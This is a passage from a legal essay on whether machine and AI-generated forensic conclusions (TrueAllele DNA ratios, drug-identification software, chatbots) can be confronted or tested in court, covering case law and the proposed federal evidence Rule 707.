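The Supreme Court has not ruled on the theory. It had no need to in *Bullcoming*, because Caylor had certified much more than the machine's number. The Harvard Law Review essay *Machines Need Not Testify* quotes Justice Sotomayor's remark in that case that the Court was not deciding whether a state could introduce a machine's raw data together with an expert's testimony, "assuming an adequate chain of custody foundation". Because the remark assumes both an expert witness and a chain of custody, it gives little support to a prosecutor who offers a printout without proving where the sample came from.

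### Readings, modelled inferences and learned conclusions

Most of these cases concerned instrument readings, which record a physical quantity or an event. In *State v. Lester*, a North Carolina case about phone records, Earls (2025) gave the examples of a seismograph registering a tremor and a flight recorder logging an aircraft's position. A person usually has to explain what a reading means. For example, B could look at a graph from the laboratory's instrument and explain why its peaks indicate cocaine.

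Other programs draw an inference by applying assumptions that people wrote into them. TrueAllele, made by the company Cybergenetics, does this with DNA mixtures. A laboratory's instrument displays the DNA in a sample as a graph of peaks, which represent genetic variants. When several people have left DNA on the same object, their peaks overlap. Many laboratories ignore peaks below a set height, because these may be noise, and so lose some of the information. TrueAllele uses all the peaks. It works through a very large number of possible explanations, each with its own set of genotypes and mixing proportions, and calculates how probable each one is given the data. It then compares the genotypes it has inferred with the suspect's and reports a likelihood ratio:

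Likelihood ratio = probability of the data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unrelated person contributed instead

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data would be a thousand times more probable if the suspect had contributed than if he had not. The odds that he contributed also depend on the other evidence, so they need not be a thousand to one. The ratio also depends on the model. For example, if the model's estimate of how often small peaks are noise is wrong, the ratio can be wrong even if the instrument works perfectly.

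No person writes out the steps by which a trained model reaches its conclusion. Suppose the laboratory gives B's graph to a chatbot and asks what the substance is. The developers chose the training material and method, but they did not write a rule that these peaks indicate cocaine. The chatbot can generate an explanation of its answer, but that explanation may not describe how it reached the answer.

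The courts' reasons for exempting machine output apply much better to instrument readings than to a chatbot's answers. Earls wrote that a machine follows pre-set instructions regardless of how people will use the output, so it produces the same data for a courtroom as for a school science fair. A chatbot may give a different answer if the prompt mentions a criminal case, or if someone asks the same question again.

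She also wrote that ambiguity, dishonesty and bias do not apply to machines. But a machine's output can be ambiguous. On the powder printout, "cocaine" could mean that cocaine was the closest match in the library, or that the match was good enough to rule out everything else. A model can also be biased if its developers trained it mostly on seized powders that turned out to be cocaine. Earls did not claim to have settled such cases. She acknowledged in a footnote that artificial intelligence might one day cast new light on the principle, and said that the appeal did not raise the question.

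### Wakefield and the programmer

New York's highest court considered TrueAllele in a murder case. In April 2010 someone strangled a man in his apartment with a guitar amplifier cord. The state police laboratory found DNA mixtures on the cord and on the victim's shirt collar and forearm. For the back of the collar, the laboratory could use only 4 of the 15 DNA locations it normally examines, and it put the probability that an unrelated person had contributed at 1 in 1,088. It thought the mixture on the cord was too complex to compare with the profile of the suspect, John Wakefield.

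Cybergenetics ran the same electronic data through TrueAllele and reported ratios of 170 quintillion for the back of the collar and 5.88 billion for the cord, both pointing to Wakefield. The laboratory's figure and TrueAllele's ratio for the collar measure different things, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless. But because the data were the same, the contrast shows how much the result depended on the method of interpretation.

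Wakefield's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code, which Cybergenetics kept as a trade secret. They argued that the program had done an analyst's job, so its source code was the declarant, the legal term for whoever makes a statement. They said Mark Perlin, who founded the company and led the program's development, was only a surrogate who repeated its results. The trial judge asked how anyone would cross-examine a computer program. The defence answered that its experts would study the code and its lawyers would then question Perlin.

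Chief Judge DiFiore (2022), in *People v Wakefield*, agreed that the TrueAllele report was testimonial, because Cybergenetics had prepared it at the prosecution's request for a pending case. But she rejected the argument that the source code was the declarant, even if the program had "some measure of 'artificial intelligence'", because nobody can cross-examine source code. Perlin and the analyst who produced the DNA data had both testified and taken questions.

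DiFiore came close to treating the programmer as the declarant. The lower appeals court had called Perlin Wakefield's "true accuser", and DiFiore agreed that Wakefield had not properly raised a separate claim to the code for use in questioning Perlin. But the trial judge had described Perlin as both the developer and the analyst, so the decision does not establish which role required him to testify. The distinction matters when a police laboratory runs someone else's program. Perlin told the court that the main barrier to adopting the method was teaching analysts enough about it to testify. An analyst without that training could describe the settings she chose, but might be unable to explain why the ratio came out in the billions rather than the thousands.

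The decision is also in tension with *Washington*. Niemeyer thought the output could not be testimonial partly because the machine was indifferent to how people would use it. DiFiore looked instead at why people had commissioned the report. Her approach makes more sense for software that prosecutors use to obtain evidence, since the purpose belongs to the people who run it. It also explains why the prosecution had to offer somebody for questioning even though the program did most of the analysis.

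Judge Rivera agreed that the conviction should stand but thought the trial court should not have admitted the TrueAllele results. She described the program as eliminating "all but the most rudimentary of human participation", and objected that independent experts had been unable to examine the assumptions that replaced human judgement. The program may well have been right, since the defence's own expert agreed that Wakefield's DNA was on the collar and the cord, and suggested only that it could have got there indirectly.

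### The argument for extending Smith

*Smith* came two years after *Wakefield* and makes the defence's argument stronger. Applied to the powder printout, it runs as follows:

1. B's opinion is worth nothing unless the software's result is true, so under *Smith* the prosecution is offering that result for its truth.
2. The software's result can be wrong in ways that B can neither detect nor explain.
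3. The laboratory ran the software to obtain evidence for a prosecution.
4. The Clause should therefore treat the result as a testimonial statement and give the defendant a way to test its source.

Step 3 matches DiFiore's reason for calling the TrueAllele report testimonial. Andrea Roth, a law professor, defended something like step 2 in *Machine Testimony* (2017). She argued that some machine output, like human testimony, is only as good as the credibility of its source. She used the term "black box dangers" for the risks that human or machine errors will make a result false by design, unclear or analytically unsound. She concluded that machines can be "witnesses" under the Sixth Amendment, and that confronting them should mean a real chance to discredit what they report.

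Step 4 is hard to reach from *Smith*, which shows why B's testimony depends on the software but not that the software is a witness. Kagan described the Clause there as applying to statements by "people not in the courtroom", and it is hard to believe that the framers meant anything else by "witnesses". The right at issue was also a right to question a particular person. No court can put a program under oath, so if a program counted as an absent witness in the ordinary sense, judges would have to exclude its output. The same reasoning could exclude phone records and thermometer readings. Roth avoids this by proposing other ways of testing machines, but courts would then have to recognize a new kind of confrontation right.

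Harvard Law Review's essay describes a future in which the practical case for Roth's view looks weaker, though it does not mention her. Some automated analysers already print "Positive" or "Negative" beside each drug once staff have prepared the samples. A laboratory could also hide suspects' names from its staff, mix known samples in with the real ones to check its accuracy, and use software to log who handled each item. The essay suggests that prosecutors could then introduce a positive result with its custody log, without calling an analyst. Backlogs would shrink, and the defence would lose less than it seems to, because an analyst who supervises thousands of automatic tests can say little about any one of them.

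The suggestion depends heavily on *Williams v. Illinois*, in which only four justices supported the reasoning that the essay uses. A custody log may also include entries that people made, and those entries are still their statements even though software stores them.

The essay itself identifies a further problem, which is a serious one for the machine-data theory. When analysts testify, the jury also hears how the laboratory handled the sample and whether it checked the equipment. If they stop testifying, that information may never come out, because gaps in the chain of custody usually affect only the weight of the evidence, and courts often accept government laboratory reports as authentic without further proof. Niemeyer, Tjoflat and Kozinski all relied on authentication to deal with faulty machines, but their opinions do not show how well it works, because authentication was not in dispute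 in the *Washington* and *Lizarraga-Tirado* appeals or in *Lester*.

### Human statements inside machine output

A defendant may not need to show that the machine is a witness, because its output often contains a person's statements. Earls separated data that a computer generates from records that it merely stores, such as emails, and from people's interpretations of data. If an analyst writes a report and saves it to a hard drive, it remains her statement. The categories are harder to apply when a program combines what somebody told it with its own calculations. A person can contribute at several points:

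- **Labels.** Each page of the printouts in *Washington* gave the operator, the sample's identity and its dilution factor, which shows how much the laboratory had thinned the blood. If a technician dilutes blood tenfold but records fivefold, a concentration calculated from that record will be half the true figure.
- **Settings.** TrueAllele's operator reviews the DNA data and tells the program how many people to assume contributed to the mixture. That is a judgement about the evidence, and the program's calculation builds on it.
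- **Prompts.** A technician who asks a chatbot which illegal drug a graph shows has already told it that the substance is illegal. If she adds that an earlier test was positive for cocaine, she has suggested the answer as well.
- **Choices among results.** TrueAllele's operator checks whether repeated runs agree, and may order more cycles or add another contributor. Somebody who asks a chatbot five times and submits the one answer of "cocaine" implies that it was typical.

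A court can apply *Smith*'s test to each contribution separately. If the sample number on the powder printout is false, the printout no longer supports B's opinion about the powder from the car, so the prosecution is relying on the technician's entry for its truth. The Clause excludes the entry only if it is also testimonial. A number typed for a police case probably is, although a court might treat it as only a chain-of-custody point.

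Some human contributions to a machine's output will not qualify as a witness's statement. The chemist who added cocaine to the reference library years ago made a claim that the printout depends on. But she was describing the substance for general reference, as a textbook author would, and not preparing evidence for a prosecution. Most people whose writing or labels went into a model's training data are in the same position.

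A court can also find that admitting a person's interpretation of a machine's output violates the Confrontation Clause. The Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Washington*, did so in *United States v. Arce* (2022). According to Dixon (2022), in *Case Summaries*, the trial court had admitted a non-expert's opinion interpreting machine-generated data that categorised images as child pornography. The appeals court held that this was a violation, but found the error harmless.

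The simplest solution is for the people who shaped the output to testify. In *Lester*, the detective explained to the jury how he had used software to reduce the phone company's records to about 100 communications between two numbers. In *Lamons*, a technical specialist described how she had converted the billing data into a readable table. In each case, the defence could ask the witness what they had selected and whether they had changed anything.

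### Prosecutors' use of the theory after Smith

After *Smith* rejected the argument that an absent analyst's findings merely explain an expert's opinion, prosecutors had more reason to argue that those findings came from a machine. *The Right to Confrontation after Smith v. Arizona*, by Andrews, a North Carolina public defender, lists machine-generated data among the theories that have emerged since the decision. Several of the rulings come from North Carolina.

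In *Lester*, prosecutors used phone records to link Andre Lester to a thirteen-year-old girl who had described having sex with him. North Carolina's Court of Appeals ordered a new trial, partly because the phone company had produced the records for the prosecution under a court order. The state's Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 2025. Justice Earls held that "truly machine-generated" raw data are neither hearsay nor testimonial. Under her reasoning, the purpose for which a record was made matters, not why the police later obtained it, so a company that logs every call for its own purposes is not preparing evidence.

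Earls then used the example of a blood test, writing that a chromatograph's data on a drunk-driving suspect's blood are the product of a machine, while an analyst's report certifying the alcohol level is a person's testimonial statement. Dixon says in *Machine-Generated Data, Lab Tests, and the Confrontation Clause* that the case may affect future confrontation issues. Andrews writes that the blood-test passage was arguably unnecessary to the decision, and so not binding, and that it conflicts with *Smith*. The comparison with phone records is weak, because a network logs a call without anyone preparing it, whereas someone has to put the right blood sample, in the right condition, into a chromatograph.

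Three rulings by the Court of Appeals in May and June 2026 show how much depends on this. NC Criminal Law's *Considering Recent Confrontation Clause Cases from the Court of Appeals* (2026) describes them as arguably inconsistent:

- In *State v. Wise*, a supervisor could testify to her conclusions from toxicology tests that another analyst had run. The court treated the values as the instruments' output, which became a human interpretation only when the supervisor reviewed and certified them.
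- In *State v. Phillips*, a nurse could testify from photographs in a colleague's report that a woman had been strangled. The court reasoned that a photograph can be checked by looking at it, whereas a drug or DNA result depends on whether the absent analyst did the test correctly.
- In *State v. Holt*, an analyst could not testify to a blood-alcohol level of 0.15, although he had studied the chromatograph's data, redone the calculations and approved the original report. He admitted that he had had no chance to check the sample for clotting, fermentation, leaks or bubbles.

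The witness in *Holt* interpreted the readings himself, as the machine-data theory allows. The court still ruled against his testimony because it also asked what had happened to the blood before it reached the machine. That is the better question when a witness tells the jury what was in a defendant's blood, and not just what was on a graph. But the court did not identify any particular statement by the absent analyst that the witness had passed on, which makes its reasoning easier to attack. The state's Supreme Court temporarily stayed the ruling in June. It had also agreed to review *State v. Clark*, the drug case in which the Court of Appeals had applied *Smith* against a substitute analyst. According to NCAJ's *State v. Clark*, the central issue in that case is whether machine-generated data can be testimonial or hearsay.

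New Mexico prosecutors won a clearer victory in a sexual-assault case. Technicians at a private laboratory had extracted DNA from swabs and run it through machines, and an analyst, Kelsey Dawson, was the first and only person to interpret the results. The trial judge excluded her testimony because she depended on the technicians' work. The Court of Appeals reversed that ruling in *State v. Gabaldon*, an unpublished opinion by Hanisee (2026). He wrote that Dawson was "no substitute" because no earlier analyst had reached a conclusion for her to repeat.

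The prosecution planned for Dawson to describe how the laboratory normally processes DNA and then go straight to the results, without saying that anyone had followed those steps in this case. Hanisee accepted that Dawson would be relying on her own presumption that the technicians had done so, not on their statements. This avoids the hearsay problem because a presumption is not somebody else's statement. But if a defence lawyer asks whether the technicians made a mistake, Dawson can say only that she presumes they did not. She can answer for her reading of the data, but the jury has to take the technicians' work on trust.

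Massachusetts' highest court read *Smith* more broadly in *Commonwealth v. Gordon* (2025). *SJC curtails substitution of forensic expert witnesses* (2025), a news report, quotes Justice Wendlandt as writing that *Smith* had rejected "independent" opinions based solely on an absent analyst's notes, report and raw data. Hanisee, by contrast, wrote that *Smith* does not address raw data. His reading is closer to the facts of *Smith*, where the dispute was about Rast's notes and report. Two of the Massachusetts justices, Georges and Gaziano, agreed that Gordon's conviction could not stand but thought the majority had gone too far, and would have treated differently an expert who independently reviews machine-generated data.

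NC Criminal Law advises trial judges to identify exactly which statements the defence objects to and what the witness relied on. On that approach, B could probably interpret a graph from the instrument, as long as other evidence tied the graph to the powder in the man's car. If the laboratory had used a chatbot and B had not analysed the data himself, he could not explain its answer. The Confrontation Clause might still not bar him from repeating that answer, in which case the defence would have to object under Rule 702 that nobody had shown it to be reliable.

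## Testing a machine's conclusion when there is no one to question

An objection under Rule 702 would at least make the judge ask whether the machine's answer is reliable. If a chatbot identified the powder and B cannot explain how, questioning B will not show whether the answer is reliable. A lawyer could question the chatbot, but it faces no penalty for a false answer. An agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reprints an account of *Matter of Weber* (2024), in which a New York court asked Microsoft's Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. Copilot replied that experts should always verify them first. The advice was sensible, but Copilot could have given it whether its calculations were right or wrong.

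The defence therefore needs other ways to find the mistakes that cross-examination might have exposed. Several exist, and each misses some mistakes that another would catch.

### Reading the source code

By reading a program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, a reviewer can find a wrong formula or a step that throws away data. In 2016 a defence expert examined the code of the Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA program developed by New York City's medical examiner, and found that it dropped some data in a way its users might not notice. Cross-examining an analyst would probably not have revealed this, because the analyst might not have known about it.

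The best-known decision on access to code is *State v. Pickett* (2021). New Jersey prosecutors charged Corey Pickett with murder after a shooting in Jersey City and used TrueAllele, the program from *Wakefield*, to link him to DNA on items police had recovered. His lawyers wanted the source code for a hearing on whether the method was reliable. Cybergenetics offered an inspection on its own terms, which included a million dollars in liability if the material leaked. Perlin, the company's founder, estimated that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The trial judge declined to order fuller access.

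New Jersey's Appellate Division reversed, holding that a defendant who shows a particular need for the code may examine it under a protective order, along with records of the program's design, testing, reported bugs and later changes. To decide whether the need exists, a judge considers how well expert testimony supports the request, how specific the request is, how to protect the company's secrets, and any other factors particular to the case. The development records largely answer Perlin's point about the eight and a half years, because a reviewer with a list of past bugs does not need to start at the first line.

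Cybergenetics argued that validation studies are a better way to test a program than reading its code. These studies measure how often the program has been wrong, which can't be learned from the code alone. But reading the code can reveal a fault that affects only an unusual kind of sample, which a study may not have included.

Later courts have reached different results. In *Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction although the defence had never seen TrueAllele's code. The decision conflicts with *Pickett* less than it seems to, because the defendant in *Wakefield* mainly argued that the code was a witness, whereas Pickett asked for the code to check a witness's claims. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey court extended *Pickett* to facial recognition. New York police had run a search that produced a possible match for a robbery suspect, and the court ordered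 prosecutors to give the defence information about the program, its error rates, any editing of the photograph and the other candidates the search had returned.

Source code cannot show that a technician loaded the wrong powder. It also shows little about why a chatbot gave a particular answer, because a chatbot's code mostly specifies how to combine an input with billions of numbers set during training.

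### Running the system again

An outside expert may learn more about a trained model by using it than by reading its code. With an independent licence, she can test the powder software on samples whose contents she knows, including ones its developers did not think to try, such as a legal anaesthetic that resembles cocaine. These tests can expose a weakness that affects many cases, but they do not show what the police technician did in this one. They are also less useful if the licence covers a newer version than the laboratory used.

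Logs supply some of the missing history. A complete log records the version, the settings, the exact prompt and every run, including unreported ones. If the technician asked a chatbot five times and it answered "cocaine" only once, the log will show all five answers. It cannot show that the graph she uploaded came from the man's powder, because it does not record where her input came from.

Missing records can be a reason to exclude evidence. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug-trafficking case, prosecutors in New York offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted from the encrypted phone service Sky ECC. Defence experts believed that AI had probably helped produce the spreadsheets and that the metadata showed several modifications. The prosecution had only a certificate stating in general terms that the files were copies from a storage medium. The judge refused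 to admit the spreadsheets without further proof of their accuracy, such as testimony from someone with personal knowledge.

A log also lets the defence repeat the same prompt to test whether the answer is stable. The court in *Weber* tried this with Copilot and got a different value each time. If the chatbot identifies the powder as cocaine from its graph in 60 runs out of 100, a prosecutor who shows the jury only one of those 60 answers has left out something important. But even 100 identical answers would not prove that the powder is cocaine, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

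Changing one input at a time shows what the answer depends on. The defence could keep the graph and delete the technician's remark that an earlier test was positive. If the answer changes, the chatbot was relying on more than the chemistry. *Machines Like Me* (2024), an article by Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules excerpted, gives two examples from image recognition. One system identified horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs, and another separated huskies from wolves by whether the picture contained snow. Both classified their original photographs well, but removing the tag or the snow would have exposed the problem. The method works only if somebody thinks of the right thing to change.

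A system's earlier outputs may also contradict the one in court. If the software identified a different substance from a nearly identical graph last month, the defence can show the jury both results, as it would with a witness's conflicting statements. A chemist who had reached both results might be able to explain the difference by pointing to a peak that only one graph contains, but when software produced them, an expert has to find the explanation. Until she does, the jury knows that at least one result is suspect but not which one.

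### Validation on similar cases

Validation means running a system on many samples whose true contents are known and counting its mistakes. This can show that a system is often wrong, even if nobody understands why. What the count implies for a particular defendant depends on the kind of cases the system handles.

Suppose the powder software never misses cocaine but wrongly reports it in 1% of samples that contain none. The laboratory tests 1,000 powders that police seized as suspected cocaine, and 900 of them are cocaine. The software reports 901 positives, one of which is wrong. The laboratory then tests 1,000 swabs from travellers' bags, and only 10 carry cocaine. The software reports about 20 positives, and about half of them are wrong. Its error rates are the same in both settings, but a positive result is much weaker evidence against a traveller than against someone whose powder the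 police seized.

A perfect score on 100 samples doesn't rule out an error rate near 3%, because a program with that error rate would still get through 100 independent tests without a mistake about one time in twenty. The samples must also resemble the case at hand. A study of pure powders provides little evidence of how well the program identifies mixtures. And a study that begins when the sample is already in the instrument can't measure how often technicians confuse one sample with another.

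Defendants often have no such studies except the developer's. In *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence* (2025), which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also excerpted, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney write that there has been little independent evaluation of the AI programs used in the justice system, partly because some of the code is proprietary. The independent tests so far have had mixed results.

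### Output from someone who "pressed the button"

These tests are useful only if a court makes the party offering the output show that it is reliable, or lets the opponent investigate. Rule 702 requires that party to show reliability when an expert relies on AI. But suppose the prosecutor leaves B out and calls the technician, who testifies that she loaded the powder and that the screen read "cocaine". She gives no expert opinion, so Rule 702 does not clearly apply. Furman, the committee's chair, describes the problem as output presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Rule 902(13) might even allow a written certificate about the system to replace her testimony.

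The output would still need authentication. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the result of a process by showing that the process produces accurate results, but the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it does. Under Rule 702, the judge must personally find that the process is more likely than not reliable.

*United States v. Gafford* (2025) shows how little the lower standard can require. A woman who suspected that someone was taking her mail posted an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her brother as a trial, and it arrived. She then posted one to herself and tracked it to Gafford's home. The appeals court held that her testimony was enough to show that the device was reliable, although she could not explain how it worked. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, considers this exactly what can happen when Rule 702's standards do not apply. The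 result seems reasonable for a consumer tracker, because people can check the location it reports, but one successful trial would be a poor reason to trust software that identifies drugs or faces.

Capra also cites *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a suit by a man whom St. Louis police arrested and jailed largely because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The program had searched a database made up mostly of people of colour who had received traffic tickets, and the officers had no training in using it. The judge let the man proceed with his claim that the police department had failed to train its officers. The case shows the harm that an untested match can do, but a rule about what juries may hear would not have prevented it, because the harm came from an arrest.

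### The text published in August 2025

The committee responded with proposed Rule 707, which it released for public comment in August 2025. The first version required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's four requirements if Rule 702 would have applied to a witness giving the same conclusion. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and electronic scales.

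The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Of the 59 that Capra analysed in his memorandum, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" would cover emails and other routine records. Capra replied, correctly, that the rule applied only to output equivalent to an expert's opinion, but so many lawyers misread the rule that it probably needed a different term. Other critics objected that nobody could tell which instruments were "simple".

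A more serious objection was that the rule might admit the kind of evidence it was meant to restrict. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) praised the rule's goals but argued that its wording would probably encourage unreliable evidence. The foundation, a law firm and policy centre that promotes free enterprise, called the proposal "not ready for primetime". Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, wanted a presumption that machine opinions can be admitted only through an expert. Waters Kraus Paul & Siegel, a firm that represents injured plaintiffs, also thought the rule would encourage parties to do without experts.

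Capra called it a misconception that Rule 707 would encourage parties to offer machine output without an expert, because they can already do so and the rule would make it harder. He has the better reading of the law, but the critics were also predicting how lawyers would behave. A party that would now pay for an expert might see the rule as official permission to try without one, especially if judges applied it loosely. One lawyer, Jeannine Kenney, told the committee that nobody would offer machine-learning evidence without an expert. If she is right, the rule would have little to restrict, and the risk that it would encourage the practice would matter more.

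Some opponents worried about cost. Stephen Herman argued that making plaintiffs prove the reliability of AI evidence would violate the Seventh Amendment, which protects jury trial in civil cases. His objection seems weak because plaintiffs' experts already have to meet this standard, but the expense could be real. Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a computer scientist and lawyer, supported the rule. They expected that judges could avoid a reliability hearing in every case by requiring early disclosure and deciding challenges before trial.

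Several critics wanted standards written specifically for machines. Capra objected that the same output would then face different tests depending on whether an expert relied on it. He also noted that courts had managed to apply Rule 702 to experts who use AI.

### Whether the problem has arrived

The Justice Department told the committee in May that it would rather have no Rule 707. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, the department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts, and that if they did, judges could require an expert under Rule 611, which lets judges control how parties present evidence. She also worried that the rule would cover technologies common in court that combine AI with other methods. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association likewise preferred to wait and see what problems arose.

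Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, disagreed, saying that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She said that when police use a tool called Cellebrite only to copy a phone's contents, the copy might not need an expert. But if investigators put the copied data into an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships, she said, the tool's conclusions should have to meet Rule 702's requirements. Andrea Roth, who has argued that machines can be witnesses, pointed out that a judge could currently admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness with no Rule 702 scrutiny, which she considered untenable. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association also told the committee that the problem exists now, especially in criminal cases.

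Reported decisions do little to settle this. *Gafford* concerned a tracking device and *Gogic* a set of processed messages, and neither involved an AI system producing the sort of opinion a chemist would give. The shortage of cases is weak evidence that the practice is rare, because defendants who plead guilty never test the evidence at a trial, and a lawyer who doesn't know that AI produced an exhibit will not object to it. The department's reliance on Rule 611 has another drawback. The rule gives judges a power they may choose not to use, so it protects the defence less than a requirement would.

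### The May 2026 redraft

Capra gave the committee three possible revisions, which differed in when they required an expert:

- always, to satisfy the judge that the output is reliable;
- ordinarily, to satisfy the judge, with an exception for unusual cases;
- always, both to satisfy the judge and to testify at the trial.

Members preferred the option with an exception. It applies only to "artificial intelligence" and states Rule 702's four requirements in full rather than referring to them. The party offering the system's output must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances", a judge could accept other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests. The party must also give its opponent reasonable notice. This option drops the exemption for simple instruments, but the rule would not cover facts beyond reasonable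 dispute that a judge may accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps.

The redraft takes its definition of the new term, AI, from a 2020 statute, which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This plainly covers a chatbot that identifies the powder. It is less clear whether it covers software that compares a graph with a library of known substances, although the defendant needs protection from a wrong answer in either case. Shapiro noted that the Justice Department uses a different definition.

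Roth read the word "provide" in the preferred version as a deliberate choice that would not always require the expert to testify live, since parties can already submit an expert's conclusions in writing at reliability hearings. A judge could therefore approve the powder software based on a written statement, and the jury might then see only the printout and the technician.

*Crawford* held that a judge's finding of reliability cannot replace cross-examination for an absent person's testimonial statements. Relying on the judge's finding is easier to defend for software, which nobody can cross-examine in the ordinary sense. But the defence could still question an expert about the validation studies and how well they fit the case. The option that required an expert at trial would have preserved that opportunity, but it would also have made Rule 707 almost redundant, because Rule 702 already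 applies to experts.

The draft note accompanying the redraft acknowledges that the lack of cross-examination is a concern and suggests two partial remedies. One is to let the opponent show that the system has produced contradictory outputs, much as Rule 806 lets a party attack the credibility of an absent person whose hearsay the court has admitted. The other is a jury instruction. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had tentatively agreed to recommend one in November 2025, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025). The November version warned jurors not to assume that evidence was reliable, or unreliable, simply because a machine produced it. The May version dropped "or unreliable", so it now warns only against trusting machines too much.

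### What a judge would look at

The note lists five matters that a judge would usually consider. The first two were in the published version, and the committee added the others in May:

1. whether the inputs are good enough, including whether the training data represent the population in the case;
2. whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances;
3. what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output;
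4. whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent can get access to it, for instance through research licences that are available in practice;
5. whether the opponent has enough information about how and why the system works, including what a human expert would have had to disclose.

The additions make the note much more useful to a defendant. A validation study might show that the powder software usually works, but only a log could show that the technician ran it five times and reported the one favourable result. Joseph Zaki, a lawyer who commented on the rule, had similarly proposed that judges consider whether a party can identify the model's version and produce records that would reveal tampering.

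The note does not say whether a defendant may see the source code. Another lawyer, Jessie Randazzo, had asked the committee to address systems whose developers keep the code or training data secret. Under the fifth factor, a judge could count secrecy against the party offering the output but would not have to order disclosure, so disputes like the one in *Pickett* would continue.

Some systems cannot be explained even with full access. The note attributes this to machines that have developed the ability to program themselves, but ordinary training is enough to cause it. If nobody can explain the process, the note says, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and by proving a low error rate, for example with validation studies. The published version had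 not specified that the party should make this showing through an expert.

Jurs and DeVito would be stricter. They argue that the test in *Daubert* covers the method as well as its results, so a judge who cannot see how a neural network reached a match should exclude the match. Feigenson and Carney would accept good testing in place of an explanation. They quote a question from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig about whether to trust an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 flights but comes with no guaranteed explanation.

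Most people would choose the aircraft that has flown, and a court that insisted on a full explanation would exclude some accurate evidence. But the comparison assumes that the next flight will be like the first hundred. The system that told huskies from wolves by the snow would also have had an excellent record until someone tested it on photographs taken indoors. The committee's compromise is reasonable if judges take "similar circumstances" seriously, because a low error rate on ordinary samples is a poor substitute for an explanation when the sample before the court is unusual.

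### Where the proposal stands

The committee agreed on May 7, 2026 that the changes were large enough to require a new round of public comment, but it did not start one because members first wanted to hear from technical experts and practising lawyers at their autumn meeting. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, which Lawyers for Civil Justice prepared for that discussion, begins with the question of whether a rule is necessary at all.

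The committee met in Boston on October 15. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an opening panel on deepfakes. A separate draft, Rule 901(c), covers deepfakes and deals with whether a recording is genuine, while Rule 707 deals with whether a conclusion acknowledged to come from a machine is reliable. Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told the panel she did not expect that there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. If she is right, courts will depend more on records of where a file came from, much as they need logs to test a machine's conclusion.

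Rule 707 is still a draft and has no legal force. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project because of concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The parent committee, which must approve any new publication, next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. Even if the rule moved ahead, it would be years from taking effect. Furman told members in May that a deepfake rule published in summer 2026 could not take effect before December 2028. On the same timetable, a rule published in summer 2027 could not take effect before December 2029.

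Until then, if the opposing side presents an AI system's conclusion through a technician, a defendant can challenge its authenticity, ask the judge to require an expert, or argue under Rule 702 that the output is in effect expert testimony. None of these guarantees that the judge will assess the system's reliability by the standard that would apply to a chemist's expert testimony.

### A proof that anyone can check

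People can test some machine conclusions without knowing anything about the machine. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The author states the theorem in Lean and then supplies the proof. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

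A machine-written proof that passes a proof checker is as good as a human one. The proof contains everything needed to show that the theorem follows, so there is nothing useful to ask its producer. It doesn't matter whether the AI system found the proof by insight or by trial and error, or whether it would give a different answer tomorrow. A sceptical reader can run the check on her own computer, see which axioms the proof uses, and recheck it with a separate program in case the first checker's kernel has a bug.

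But the kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the theorem as written. Suppose a company asks an AI system to prove that a program sorts customers' names correctly, and an engineer writes the theorem as "the output is always in alphabetical order". A program that deletes every name satisfies this, because an empty list counts as being in alphabetical order. Lean would accept the proof, although the program is useless. The engineer forgot to require that the output contain the same names as the input, and checking the proof cannot reveal that omission.

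Anyone who doubts a checked proof can repeat the check, so the person presenting it is not laundering responsibility merely because she cannot explain how the machine found it. But she, or somebody her audience can reach, needs to be able to explain why the formal theorem means what she says it means in English.

Little forensic evidence can meet this standard. Lean could verify that a DNA program calculates its likelihood ratio as its mathematical model specifies, which would rule out some of the coding errors that Pickett's lawyers wanted to look for. But it could not verify that the model describes real DNA mixtures well, or that the technician loaded the right sample. A court can learn those things only from experiments, records and people who can answer questions about both.

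## Experts and lawyers who submit AI work as their own

A machine's conclusion is easier to challenge when a person has signed it. A lawyer can ask an expert how she reached the opinions in her report, and a judge can ask a lawyer where he found the cases in his brief. Both powers exist in civil suits, since neither comes from the Confrontation Clause. The rules behind them are older than generative AI.

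### The mouthpiece rule

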